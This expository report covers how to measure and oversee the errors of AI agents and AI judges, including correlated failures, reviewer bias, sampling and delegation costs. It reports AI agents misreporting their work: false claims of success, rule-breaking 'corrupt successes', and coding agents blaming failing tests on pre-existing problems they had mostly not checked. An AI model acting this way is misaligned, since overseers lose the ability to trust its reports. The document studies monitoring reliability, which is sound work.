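The most direct remedy for false success is to compare what the agent said with what the system contains. If the agent claims to have refunded $686, a program can look for the refund. Unlike an AI judge with access to the database, the program does not read the agent's closing message or an earlier reviewer's note, so neither can affect its result.

But an agent can reach the right final state while breaking the rules, as the corrupt successes on tau-bench showed, so somebody also has to check the steps. To test how much this helps, Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, copied correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each copy. For four of the six types of fault, the reply to the customer stayed exactly the same.

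A small model from 2024 that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because it saw the same text in both cases. When the same model saw all the steps and was told to check each one, it found every one of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

That result is encouraging but hard to apply to real work. The faults were simple and artificial, and 100 correct runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 3.6 percent. If 5 percent of real runs contained a fault, nearly half of the model's flags would be wrong at that rate. The model also largely overlooked the reply. When Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply, the model always caught one of the four promises tested and almost never caught the other three.

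### Hiding what could bias the reviewer

A company can reduce several of these biases by limiting what the reviewer sees. It can hide the agent's closing message and stated reasoning from a reviewer who only needs to know what the agent did. It can also hide earlier verdicts and how the case ended.

Hiding information has a drawback, because some of it is useful to the reviewer. The doctors in the emergency study could read the later hospital records, and might not have known what the patient really had without them. One compromise is to review in two stages. The reviewer first sees the log up to the decision and records whether the decision was reasonable given what the agent knew. The company then reveals the ending, and the reviewer records whether the decision was right. The two judgments are recorded separately because a reasonable decision can turn out to be wrong.

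The same approach would work for notes from earlier reviewers. Brown and colleagues tried warning the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable. With the warning, the judge abandoned 5 percent of its correct verdicts after seeing a false note, down from 18 percent. But it also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts after seeing an accurate note, 12 percent instead of 30 percent. They therefore argue against making judges ignore such notes altogether. That makes sense when the aim is to catch as many errors as possible. To estimate an error rate, it would be safer to use the verdict the judge recorded before seeing the note, and keep the revised verdict for deciding what to do about the run.

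### Calibrating on a random sample

A company can also measure its judge's accuracy on the company's own work by having experts review a random sample. Planting errors is cheaper than expert review, but natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. The experts should not know the judge's verdicts, and the sample has to include runs that the judge passed.

In the earlier example, the judge flagged 65 of 1,000 runs, and 20 of the 1,000 contained an error. If experts reviewed all 65 flagged runs and a random 200 of the 935 that the judge passed, they would find 16 errors in the first group and, most likely, one or none in the second. If they found one, the 935 could contain from one to about 26 errors, which would put the overall error rate between roughly 1.7 and 4.2 percent. This method doesn't need the Rogan-Gladen formula or any assumption that the judge is as accurate on this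 work as it was elsewhere.

The experts could instead have ignored the judge and reviewed 265 random runs. They would probably have found about five errors, giving a range of 0.6 to 4.3 percent for the error rate. The judge's flags therefore raise the lower limit but hardly change the upper one, which depends on how many of the runs it passed somebody has read.

All of this assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) examined a well-known benchmark that pairs questions about databases with expert-written queries meant to answer them. They checked 200 randomly chosen pairs and judged 68 of them (34 percent) to be wrong. The benchmark's maintainers had meanwhile released a corrected version based on an expert review, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors. Auditors disagree as well, with other audits of this benchmark and a similar one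 putting the error rate anywhere from 7 to more than 50 percent.

Expert mistakes matter most when the agent makes few mistakes. If experts wrongly flag 2 percent of sound runs, they will report an error rate of about 2 percent for an agent that makes none. A second expert who rechecks the flagged runs can remove some of these false alarms, but will miss any errors in the runs the first expert passed.

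## Failures that agents and reviewers share

Adding a second reviewer reduces the number of missed errors only if the two reviewers miss different ones. *Correlated failure* means that errors occur together more often than independent errors would. It can take three forms:

- One agent makes the same error in many tasks.
- Different models make the same error.
- A reviewer misses the error that the agent missed.

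A company that overlooks repeated errors will overestimate how informative its sample is. If it overlooks errors that models share, it will trust their agreement too much. Errors that both the agent and the reviewer miss don't appear in the count.

### One error repeated across many tasks

Suppose an airline's agent misreads the policy on group bookings. It will probably make the same mistake on most group bookings, so checking 20 of them tells the airline little more than checking one. Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the *design effect*:

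1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of runs of each type of task, and r is the correlation between runs of the same type. If r is 0, two group bookings are no more alike in their errors than any other two runs. If r is 1, the runs of a type are either all wrong or all right. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated runs of AI code editing.

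Suppose the airline checks 1,000 runs, 20 from each of 50 types, and r is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the sample gives as much information as 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95, independent runs. If 8 percent of the runs contain an error, the 95 percent interval for the error rate is roughly 4 to 15 percent. An analyst who treated the runs as independent would report 6.5 to 9.8 percent.

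Checking more runs of the same types hardly helps. If the airline checked 200 runs of each type, the 10,000 runs would be equivalent to only about 99.5 independent ones. The limit for 50 types is 50 / 0.5 = 100, however many runs it checks. If it spread the original 1,000 runs over 500 types, with two runs of each, they would be equivalent to 667 independent runs.

The value of 0.5 is plausible. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, usually ran agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks. The correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests multi-step tasks with tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests research across several documents. But 0.5 may be too high for loosely defined types, because two different group bookings are presumably less alike than two attempts at one question.

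The correlation may also rise as agents improve. GPT-5 had a higher correlation than GPT-4o at all three GAIA difficulty levels because it more consistently got the same questions right. Both models are old, but if the pattern continues, repeated runs will become less informative. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with a typical mix of variation, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running 10 questions 40 times each.

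The design effect applies to doctors too. A doctor's habits affect all of their patients, so 20 patients of one doctor are not 20 independent tests of medical care. Different doctors don't err independently either, because they learn from the same textbooks and often lack the same equipment. The doctors in the CHAMPS study of child deaths missed sepsis much more often than malaria, for which quick tests exist.

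Some errors are made by only one doctor. If 50 doctors see equal numbers of patients and one of them has misunderstood a dosing rule, the mistake affects about 2 percent of the patients to whom the rule applies. When one model handles every group booking, a misunderstood rule about group bookings could affect all of them.

### The same error in different models

A company might hope to avoid this by using models from several developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They used data from two public leaderboards: Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and Hugging Face's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

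| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60 percent | 33 percent |
| Hugging Face | 42 percent | 13 percent |

Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably converge on them too. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share an error. Comparing models with each other is more informative. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after they accounted for company and architecture. As models improve, those from different companies may therefore be making more similar mistakes.

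They also found correlated errors in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. In a simulation based on these ratings, 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared error may not explain the whole difference.

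Shared errors also distort the results when one model judges another. If the judge would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when it disagrees.

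Using a panel of judges does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. Kohli used the design effect with judges in place of runs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

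9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent.

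Many of Kohli's items were ambiguous, which could make the judges look more alike. But even on items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. The three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies, so choosing judges from different companies would not have helped much.

People share errors too, although apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones across three datasets. This comparison somewhat favors people, because the majority view of human annotators counted as the correct answer.

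### Judges of a different kind

The nine judges were all language models, and a judge that works differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two *decision models*, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The study compared them with inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments that people had also made.

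Rao and Callison-Burch then took 84 errors that Jev, one of the decision models, had been most confident about. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. They conclude that a judge built differently does not necessarily make different errors.

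Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers. On datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Still, combining the two kinds of judge saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with cutoffs chosen in hindsight. In this setup, a decision model handled the cases it was sure of, and one of these language models handled the rest.

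Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a more diverse pair of reviewers may still miss many of the same errors. Suppose two reviewers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each reviewer accepts 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2 percent. Replacing one reviewer with an equally accurate but less similar one might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the rate of shared errors to 3.3 percent. Cutting each reviewer's error rate to 7 percent while the correlation stays at 0.36 would lower the shared rate more, to 2.8 percent.

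Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 models with public weights, using each model's internal activity to determine whether it treated a claim as true. Pairs from different model families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With another way of reading the internal activity, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent. A company choosing a second reviewer should therefore consider its accuracy at least as much as who made it.

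### When an agent writes its own tests

An agent and its reviewer are most likely to share blind spots when the agent checks its own work. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI can replace human code review, concedes that a model may fail to flag the security flaws it tends to write.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well coding agents notice their own mistakes in *FEATUREARC*. They gave ten agents 73 software features to build in stages. In one example, the agent first adds a command that starts a task, then one that also waits for the task to finish, and then support for files. The agent can write and run its own tests, but it never sees the hidden tests that check whether each stage works, and nobody tells it when a stage has failed.

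The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8 percent of stages. Of those stages, 52.7 percent passed the hidden tests of the new behavior, only slightly more than the 50.4 percent of all stages. Passing self-tests were even weaker evidence of success after a failed stage, where only 24.5 percent of the stages with passing self-tests also passed the hidden tests.

One reason is that an agent can misread a requirement and put the same misreading into both the code and the test. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the specifications explicitly stated the behavior the agent got wrong. In the other 26, the agent could have inferred it from the specifications or the existing code.

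Undetected mistakes then affected later work. In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure, the agents never noticed the earlier error. Inherited defects contributed to 72.9 percent of failures in later stages. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6 percent of first stages but completed 49.3 percent of whole features.

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it started. It had run the test on the original code to check this in only 23 of those 321 stages.

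### A blind spot that two reviewers share

A separate reviewer can have the same blind spot as the agent. Suppose an airline's agent makes 100 errors, and 20 of them break a rule that appears only in a document that neither the agent nor its two reviewers can see. Each reviewer finds 90 percent of the other 80 errors, independently of the other reviewer. On average,

- each reviewer finds 72 errors,
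- both find the same 64.8, and
- at least one of them finds 79.2.

Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two samples, gives 72 × 72 / 64.8 = 80 errors. The airline would conclude that its reviewers had missed about one error, when they had missed about 21. The estimate is right for the 80 visible errors, but the overlap contains no information about the other 20. The estimate would still be 80 even if each reviewer found 99 percent of the visible errors.

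*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result for AI code review. Three Claude models reviewed 90 patches (proposed code changes) written by various agents. All the patches had passed a benchmark's original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Every model accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong patches at low, medium and high effort.

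Claude Opus 5.5, at medium effort, rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and Claude Haiku 5.5, at high effort, rejected 27. They rejected 22 of the same patches, so at least one model rejected 34 and both accepted the other 21. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 29 × 27 / 22, or about 36 wrong patches, which would mean that both models had accepted only about two.

This result has two weaknesses. Both reviewers were Claude models, and reviewers from different developers might have overlapped less. An AI model that examined the stricter tests also judged that 32 of the 55 patches may have failed because the tests required something the original request didn't ask for, so some of the 21 may have been reasonable to accept. The example shows how badly the estimate can fail, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

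Training may explain some of the shared misses. Shen and colleagues found that Opus could reproduce much of the official fix for many of these problems from the problem description alone, probably because it had seen the code in training. Opus accepted 71 percent of the wrong patches when it seemed to rely on such a memory in its review, and 46 percent otherwise. It may have accepted patches that resembled the remembered fix without checking them closely enough. But harder problems could also explain the difference, and another copy of Opus judged which reviews relied on memory.

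Across all the settings, the models wrongly accepted patches 290 times, but in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect. A company could find some errors by reading the comments on work that its reviewers passed.

### What agreement and overlap can reveal

In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) work out what a company can learn about missed cases when AI models choose which items a human expert sees. In their example, three AI reviewers screen 1,000 research papers and nominate 200. Experts read those 200 and accept 120. Nobody knows how many of the other 800 papers the experts would have accepted.

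| Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The AI reviewers agree | Nothing certain about whether they are right |
| Experts accept 120 of the 200 nominations | The reviewers found between 13 and 100 percent of the acceptable papers |
| Records show which reviewer nominated each accepted paper | They found at most 44 percent, if their finds tend to overlap |
| Experts read a random sample of the other 800 | An estimate of how many acceptable papers the reviewers missed |

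Agreement between reviewers is uninformative because reviewers with the same blind spot agree whether they are right or wrong. The lower limit of 13 percent (120 / 920) comes from assuming that all 800 unread papers were acceptable.

Chang and Zhang calculate the upper limit of 44 percent from the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate. The first reviewer alone found 30 of these, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. If the two worked independently, they would have missed 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers. They would have missed even more if papers found by one were also more likely to be found by the other. Adding the 120 papers that the reviewers did find gives at least 270 acceptable papers, so the reviewers found at most 44 percent of them. This limit can be wrong if the reviewers are specialists, because specialists may find few of the same papers even when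 they miss nothing.

The same method applies to errors, with flagged runs in place of nominated papers. In the airline example, each reviewer found 7.2 errors that the other missed, and both found 64.8, so the minimum number that both missed is 7.2 × 7.2 / 64.8 = 0.8. This minimum is correct but useless to the airline, because the reviewers missed about 21. High overlap is therefore not evidence that reviewers missed few errors, although low overlap can show that they missed many.

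A random sample of the unflagged work avoids this problem. In the example with 1,000 papers, reading 192 of the 800 unflagged papers would estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95 percent confidence. Adding AI reviewers does not increase the required sample size. A fourth reviewer similar to the first three would find at most 30 more acceptable papers and would reveal little about how many remained.

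Chang and Zhang define an acceptable paper as one that the expert would accept. If the expert and the AI reviewers miss the same errors, the random sample won't reveal them. For example, an expert who reads the airline's logs without the missing document would miss all 20 hidden errors.

Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an expert. Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because both have accepted the false one. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method detected between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in their written answers. An airline could use the same method by asking two AI judges whether a cancellation followed the policy, and separately whether it broke the policy. But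 if both judges consistently misread the policy and wrongly answered yes to the first question, they would answer no to the second, and the method would miss their error.

### Why repeated errors are easier to remove

Correlated errors can be easier to remove than unrelated ones, even though they make the error rate harder to estimate. Suppose group bookings are 1 percent of the airline's runs and the agent gets every one wrong. A reviewer who can recognize the mistake has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example in 300 random runs. The airline can then search all its logs for group bookings, compensate the affected customers and test every later version of the agent on such bookings. If the same number of errors were unrelated, finding one would not help the airline find the others.

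A common misunderstanding is easier to correct in an AI agent than among doctors. A hospital has to retrain many doctors, some of whom will forget. A company can correct its agent's instructions once, and the correction reaches every later run, although the company still has to test whether the agent follows it.

Coding agents also seem better at fixing errors than at noticing them. In FeatureArc, agents noticed an earlier failure in only 50 stages but repaired it in 34 of those. Patel and colleagues found the same pattern with delayed software defects.

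The advantage depends on somebody recognizing the first example and on the log containing something to search for. A company can search for group bookings, but not for travelers who forgot to mention a dinner. Anthropic could search its logs for incidents because internet access usually leaves recognizable signs.

The airline's new test for group bookings might also fail to reveal that the agent makes a similar mistake with children's fares. And when the company replaces the model, the new one may misread a different rule, affecting every customer from its first day.

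### Where independent evidence can come from

Reviewers can share blind spots, so a company should judge an additional check by whether it brings information that the agent and the existing reviewers lacked.

Running the same reviewer again usually adds very little. Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 reviews at high effort, and none of its verdicts changed. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16 percent, but occasional changes would not help with errors that the reviewer consistently misses.

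A model from another developer may notice something new, though the studies of shared error suggest the gain is often small. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes testing this by planting known defects in code, then comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model and an unrelated one. This test would be more relevant to companies than multiple-choice questions because it would measure whether a reviewer catches errors in another model's work.

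The state of the system is better evidence, because a program can check it without relying on what the agent said. But somebody has to decide what the program should check, and if the agent or a similar model writes the check and misreads the policy in the same way, the check may contain the same error. FeatureArc's hidden tests were more independent because they came from the history of real projects.

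Data from outside the airline can reveal errors that its own systems miss. A bank statement might show that a customer received a refund twice when the airline's database lists it only once. An accident report or a customer's complaint can show that the airline never recorded the right information. Such evidence may arrive late and cover only some cases, but it does not depend on what the agent wrote in its log.

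Human experts bring different knowledge, and a study of code review suggests that their errors only partly overlap with those of AI. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 real bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the project accepted the code, and the other half were discovered afterwards. The researchers chose this even split, so it does not measure how often human reviewers catch bugs.

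The top five findings of the best AI reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, included 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and still 64.2 percent of those they had missed. Together, the human reviewers and the AI caught 82.1 percent of all the bugs. They would have caught about 86 percent if their misses had been independent, so they missed the same bugs more often than chance would predict.

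Human reviewers were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. The AI reviewers did worse on bugs that were not visible in the changed code. Their scores fell by up to 25.5 percentage points on two large private projects, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. This suggests that a person who knows the company's systems is more useful as a second reviewer than one who sees only what the AI saw.

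A person who reads the AI's verdict first may lose some of this independence. Yang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers sometimes trusted misleading descriptions written by the code's author, and a hurried person could do the same.

The 82.1 percent figure is based only on bugs that somebody eventually found, so it does not measure how many bugs people and AI both never found.

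## Which error estimates would change a delegation decision

A company can give any piece of work to a person, give it to an agent and check the result, or give it to an agent without checking the result. Measuring errors costs money, so an estimate is worth having only if it could change which of these the company chooses.

In health economics, the *value of information* is the average gain from learning a number before making a decision. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* (Glynn, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) calculates it for a model that compares two breast cancer treatments. Only two of the model's 21 uncertain inputs were worth learning on their own, because learning any one of the other 19 would not have changed the choice of treatment.

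A company can apply a rough version of this test by checking whether the lowest and highest plausible values of an estimate lead to different choices. If they do, better data could help; otherwise, the company can decide now. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) recommends agreeing on the thresholds before anyone sees the results, which makes them harder to change afterwards.

### The break-even cost of an error

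Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple rule for finding the threshold:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / extra escaped errors per task

Suppose delegating saves 18 minutes per task, after subtracting the time spent checking the agent's work, and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks than a person working alone would make. Delegating then saves time overall if an escaped error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix.

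Suppose delegating could plausibly add from one to six errors per 100 tasks. The break-even loss per extra error then falls from 1,800 minutes at one error to 300 at six. The table shows how many minutes per task the company gains or loses by delegating.

| Cost of an escaped error | 1 extra error per 100 | 3 extra errors per 100 | 6 extra errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | +17.4 | +16.2 | +14.4 |
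| 600 minutes | +12 | 0 | −18 |
| 3,000 minutes | −12 | −72 | −162 |

At 60 minutes per error the company should delegate, and at 3,000 it should not, whichever error rate is correct. A better estimate is useful only in the middle row. If one and six extra errors are equally likely there, delegating loses an average of three minutes per task, so the company would not delegate. If it could learn the true rate first, there is an even chance that it would delegate and gain 12 minutes per task, for an average gain of six. Over 1,000 tasks, the company should therefore spend at most 100 hours on an audit.

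Lijo applies the rule to an experiment with management consultants, on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and got the answer right 84.5 percent of the time. Those given GPT-4 and some advice on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. GPT-4 therefore saved 11.5 minutes but added 24.5 percentage points of error, so the two options break even if a wrong answer is as bad as losing 11.5 / 0.245, or about 47, minutes. A wrong recommendation to a client is surely worse than that. It would probably still be worse than the break-even point if the true accuracy gap were only ten points, which would raise that point to 115 minutes. A larger experiment would have measured the gap more precisely without changing the decision.

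The time saved is also uncertain, but it is usually easier to measure than the errors. When an agent saves no time, its error rate matters only if its work might be better than a person's.

### How long to check

Lijo also models how long a person should spend checking an agent's draft. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average if there is one, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Checking stops paying when the agent's error rate is below

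5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

In the first minute of checking, the person has about a one in five chance of finding an error if there is one, and finding it saves 590 minutes. At an error rate of 0.85 percent, that minute therefore saves an average of 0.0085 × 590 / 5 = 1 minute, which is as much time as it takes.

Above the threshold, the best checking time is

5 × ln(error rate / 0.85%)

This gives about 9 minutes of checking at an error rate of 5 percent and 12 minutes at 10 percent. In both cases the person stops when the share of drafts with an undiscovered error falls to 0.85 percent. A better agent therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, unless its error rate is below 0.85 percent before any checking.

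Someone who is going to check the agent's work anyway can save less time by learning the exact error rate than by finding errors faster. If rates of 1 and 10 percent are equally likely, the best plan is to check as if the rate were the average, 5.5 percent. Learning the true rate would then save 2.8 minutes per task. Halving the time it takes to find an error, perhaps by having the agent link each figure to its source, would save 5.4 minutes.

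The model makes several assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- However long the person has searched, an error still in the draft is as likely as ever to turn up in the next minute.
- Repairs are sound, and there are no false alarms.
- The person counts the cost of an escaped error as fully as their own time.
- The person decides in advance how long to check.

The assumption about searching is doubtful for agents, because a reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose the agent errs in 10 percent of drafts and the reviewer cannot recognize a fifth of those errors. Then, however long the check lasts, 2 percent of drafts pass review with such an error, in addition to the 0.85 percent. Halving the agent's error rate would cut the total from 2.85 to 1.85 percent, so a better agent would make the work more accurate after all.

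### Why trusting too much costs more

Suppose the agent errs in 10 percent of drafts but the person believes the figure is 1 percent. They check each draft for less than a minute instead of 12 minutes, which saves about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs. But they miss errors in 8.5 percent of drafts instead of 0.85 percent, which adds 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

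Now suppose the true rate is 1 percent and the person believes it is 10 percent. They waste more than 11 minutes checking, but the extra errors they catch reduce the net loss to only seven minutes. So when the range of plausible error rates is wide, the upper end deserves more attention than the lower end.

### Showing that an agent needs no checking

A company that wants to stop checking has to show that the error rate is below the threshold. If auditors find no errors in 352 drafts, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.85 percent, assuming the auditors miss nothing and the drafts are independent. If many of the drafts are the same kind of task, the company needs to check more of them.

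Even a good agent would often fail this test. An agent with an error rate of 0.5 percent, safely below the threshold, has only a 17 percent chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row.

But the company may not need such strong proof, because skipping the check loses little time when the error rate is just above the threshold. The loss per draft is about four seconds at an error rate of 1 percent, six minutes at 3 percent, and nearly 16 minutes at 5 percent. With 99 clean audits, the company could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 3 percent and the loss below about six minutes. If that loss is acceptable, the company doesn't need the other 253 audits.

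The agent may also change before the audits are finished. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts job interviews, using reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. Most of the change in its reliability happened between the company's recorded updates. They estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the company could not have ruled out a change as large as the one around the biggest update. This estimate is rough, with an interval of 1 to 21 weeks, and applies to one agent. If five weeks is right, a company would need to audit about 70 drafts a week to reach 352 before its evidence was out of date.

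Zhang and Esposito also prove that evaluation has no value if the company would make the same repairs whatever the results. In their case, new findings arrived about every two weeks, but the company updated the live agent only three times in five months. More frequent evaluation would have helped little unless the company could also act on the findings faster.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

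Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' accounts, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when the error rate was above 27 / 600 = 4.5 percent.

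When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but not gradually. At 2 percent, it made no lookups in three quarters of reviews. At 10 percent and above, it made all nine lookups in every review. It made some but not all of the lookups in only 4 percent of reviews, although a partial check would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

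Lijo then planted errors in 30 percent of the briefs and told the reviewer that the rate was 3 percent. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of the briefs. When told the correct rate, it checked every brief and missed nothing. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Adding an instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the stated rate unverified and then checked nothing.

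The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed the mistake, so the false error rate caused harm by leading the reviewer to put in less effort. A company could easily cause the same problem by giving its AI reviewers an outdated error rate.

The experiment also produced an estimate that would have changed a decision, because the company in this scenario could have stopped checking. The smaller Claude model that wrote the drafts made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. If those briefs count as independent, its error rate was below 2.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is under the 4.5 percent at which a full check becomes worthwhile. However, many of the briefs came from the same company accounts, so they provide less evidence than 140 independent briefs would. The experiment also used a single reviewer model whose instructions stated all the costs, so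 it provides little evidence about how people behave.

### When the person delegating does not pay for the errors

An employee who delegates a task saves their own time, but mistakes may harm the employer or a customer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models what happens when employees choose between doing the work themselves, delegating it and checking the result, and delegating it without checking.

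In their main example, the employee succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI at 65 percent. A success instead of a failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the company, and the company bears 30 percent of the cost of the employee's effort. Take an employee for whom a task costs two units of effort, and who is too poor at checking for it to be worth the trouble. If they delegate,

- the employee loses 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units from extra failures and saves 2 units of effort, a gain of 0.6, and
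- the company loses 0.10 × 26 = 2.6 units and saves 0.6, a loss of 2.

The employee delegates although the company would rather they didn't. Because the employee has not misjudged the AI, showing them a more accurate error rate would not change their decision.

A better AI can make this worse. Suppose a task takes another employee only one unit of effort. With the AI at 65 percent, they would lose 0.4 units by delegating, so they do the work themselves. If the AI improves to 70 percent, they would gain 0.3 units by delegating, so they delegate and the company loses one unit.

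In this model the employee does best by delegating either everything or nothing, so a small change in the AI's accuracy can move all of their work to or from the AI. At that point the choice barely matters to the employee, but it may matter a great deal to the company. The earlier result that mistakes near the threshold do little harm therefore holds only when the person deciding bears all the consequences of errors. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding employees for visible checking leads more of them to check.

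One clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings illustrates the model. Working alone, the clinician agreed with experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 15 of 38, and the readings took about a third less time. By Lijo's rule, using the AI is worthwhile if avoiding one error is worth less than the time taken by about six unaided readings. But a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance. If the AI doesn't affect accuracy, using it simply saves time, so a better estimate of its effect on errors could change the decision.

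### Errors by task type, compared with a person's

An average error rate can lead a company to delegate too much. Suppose delegating a task saves 18 minutes, but each extra error wastes 600. Ninety percent of tasks are routine, and the agent makes one extra error per 100 of them. On the other 10 percent, it makes ten per 100. The overall rate is 1.9 extra errors per 100 tasks, so delegating everything saves a net 6.6 minutes per task. Delegating only the routine tasks saves 10.8 minutes, averaged over all tasks, because it avoids a net loss of 42 minutes on each unusual one. Knowing the separate rates can therefore save another 4.2 minutes per task, provided that somebody can recognize an unusual task before assigning it.

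General accuracy scores are even less useful than an average error rate. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares two models by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases. In the paper's illustration, a team that could follow up only a few cases would have been about $4,500 a month worse off with the higher-scoring model (0.770 against 0.747).

A delegation decision depends on how each of these rates compares with that of the person who would otherwise do the work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' code changes needed fixing 1.34 percentage points more often than people's. If delegating a change saves an hour, an error would have to waste 60 / 0.0134, or about 4,500 minutes, to cancel the average saving. Using the agents' full rate of 3.68 percent would put that figure at about 1,600 minutes, because it ignores the errors people would have made.

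The comparison also depends on the agent and on what counts as an error. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged code changes for 90 days and looked for later commits that reverted something in the file each change had altered most. Such commits followed 11.5 percent of people's changes, 14.5 percent of those by the agent Devin and 6.1 percent of those by OpenAI's Codex. But in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, Codex needed fixes more often than Devin (5.5 percent versus 3.7 percent).

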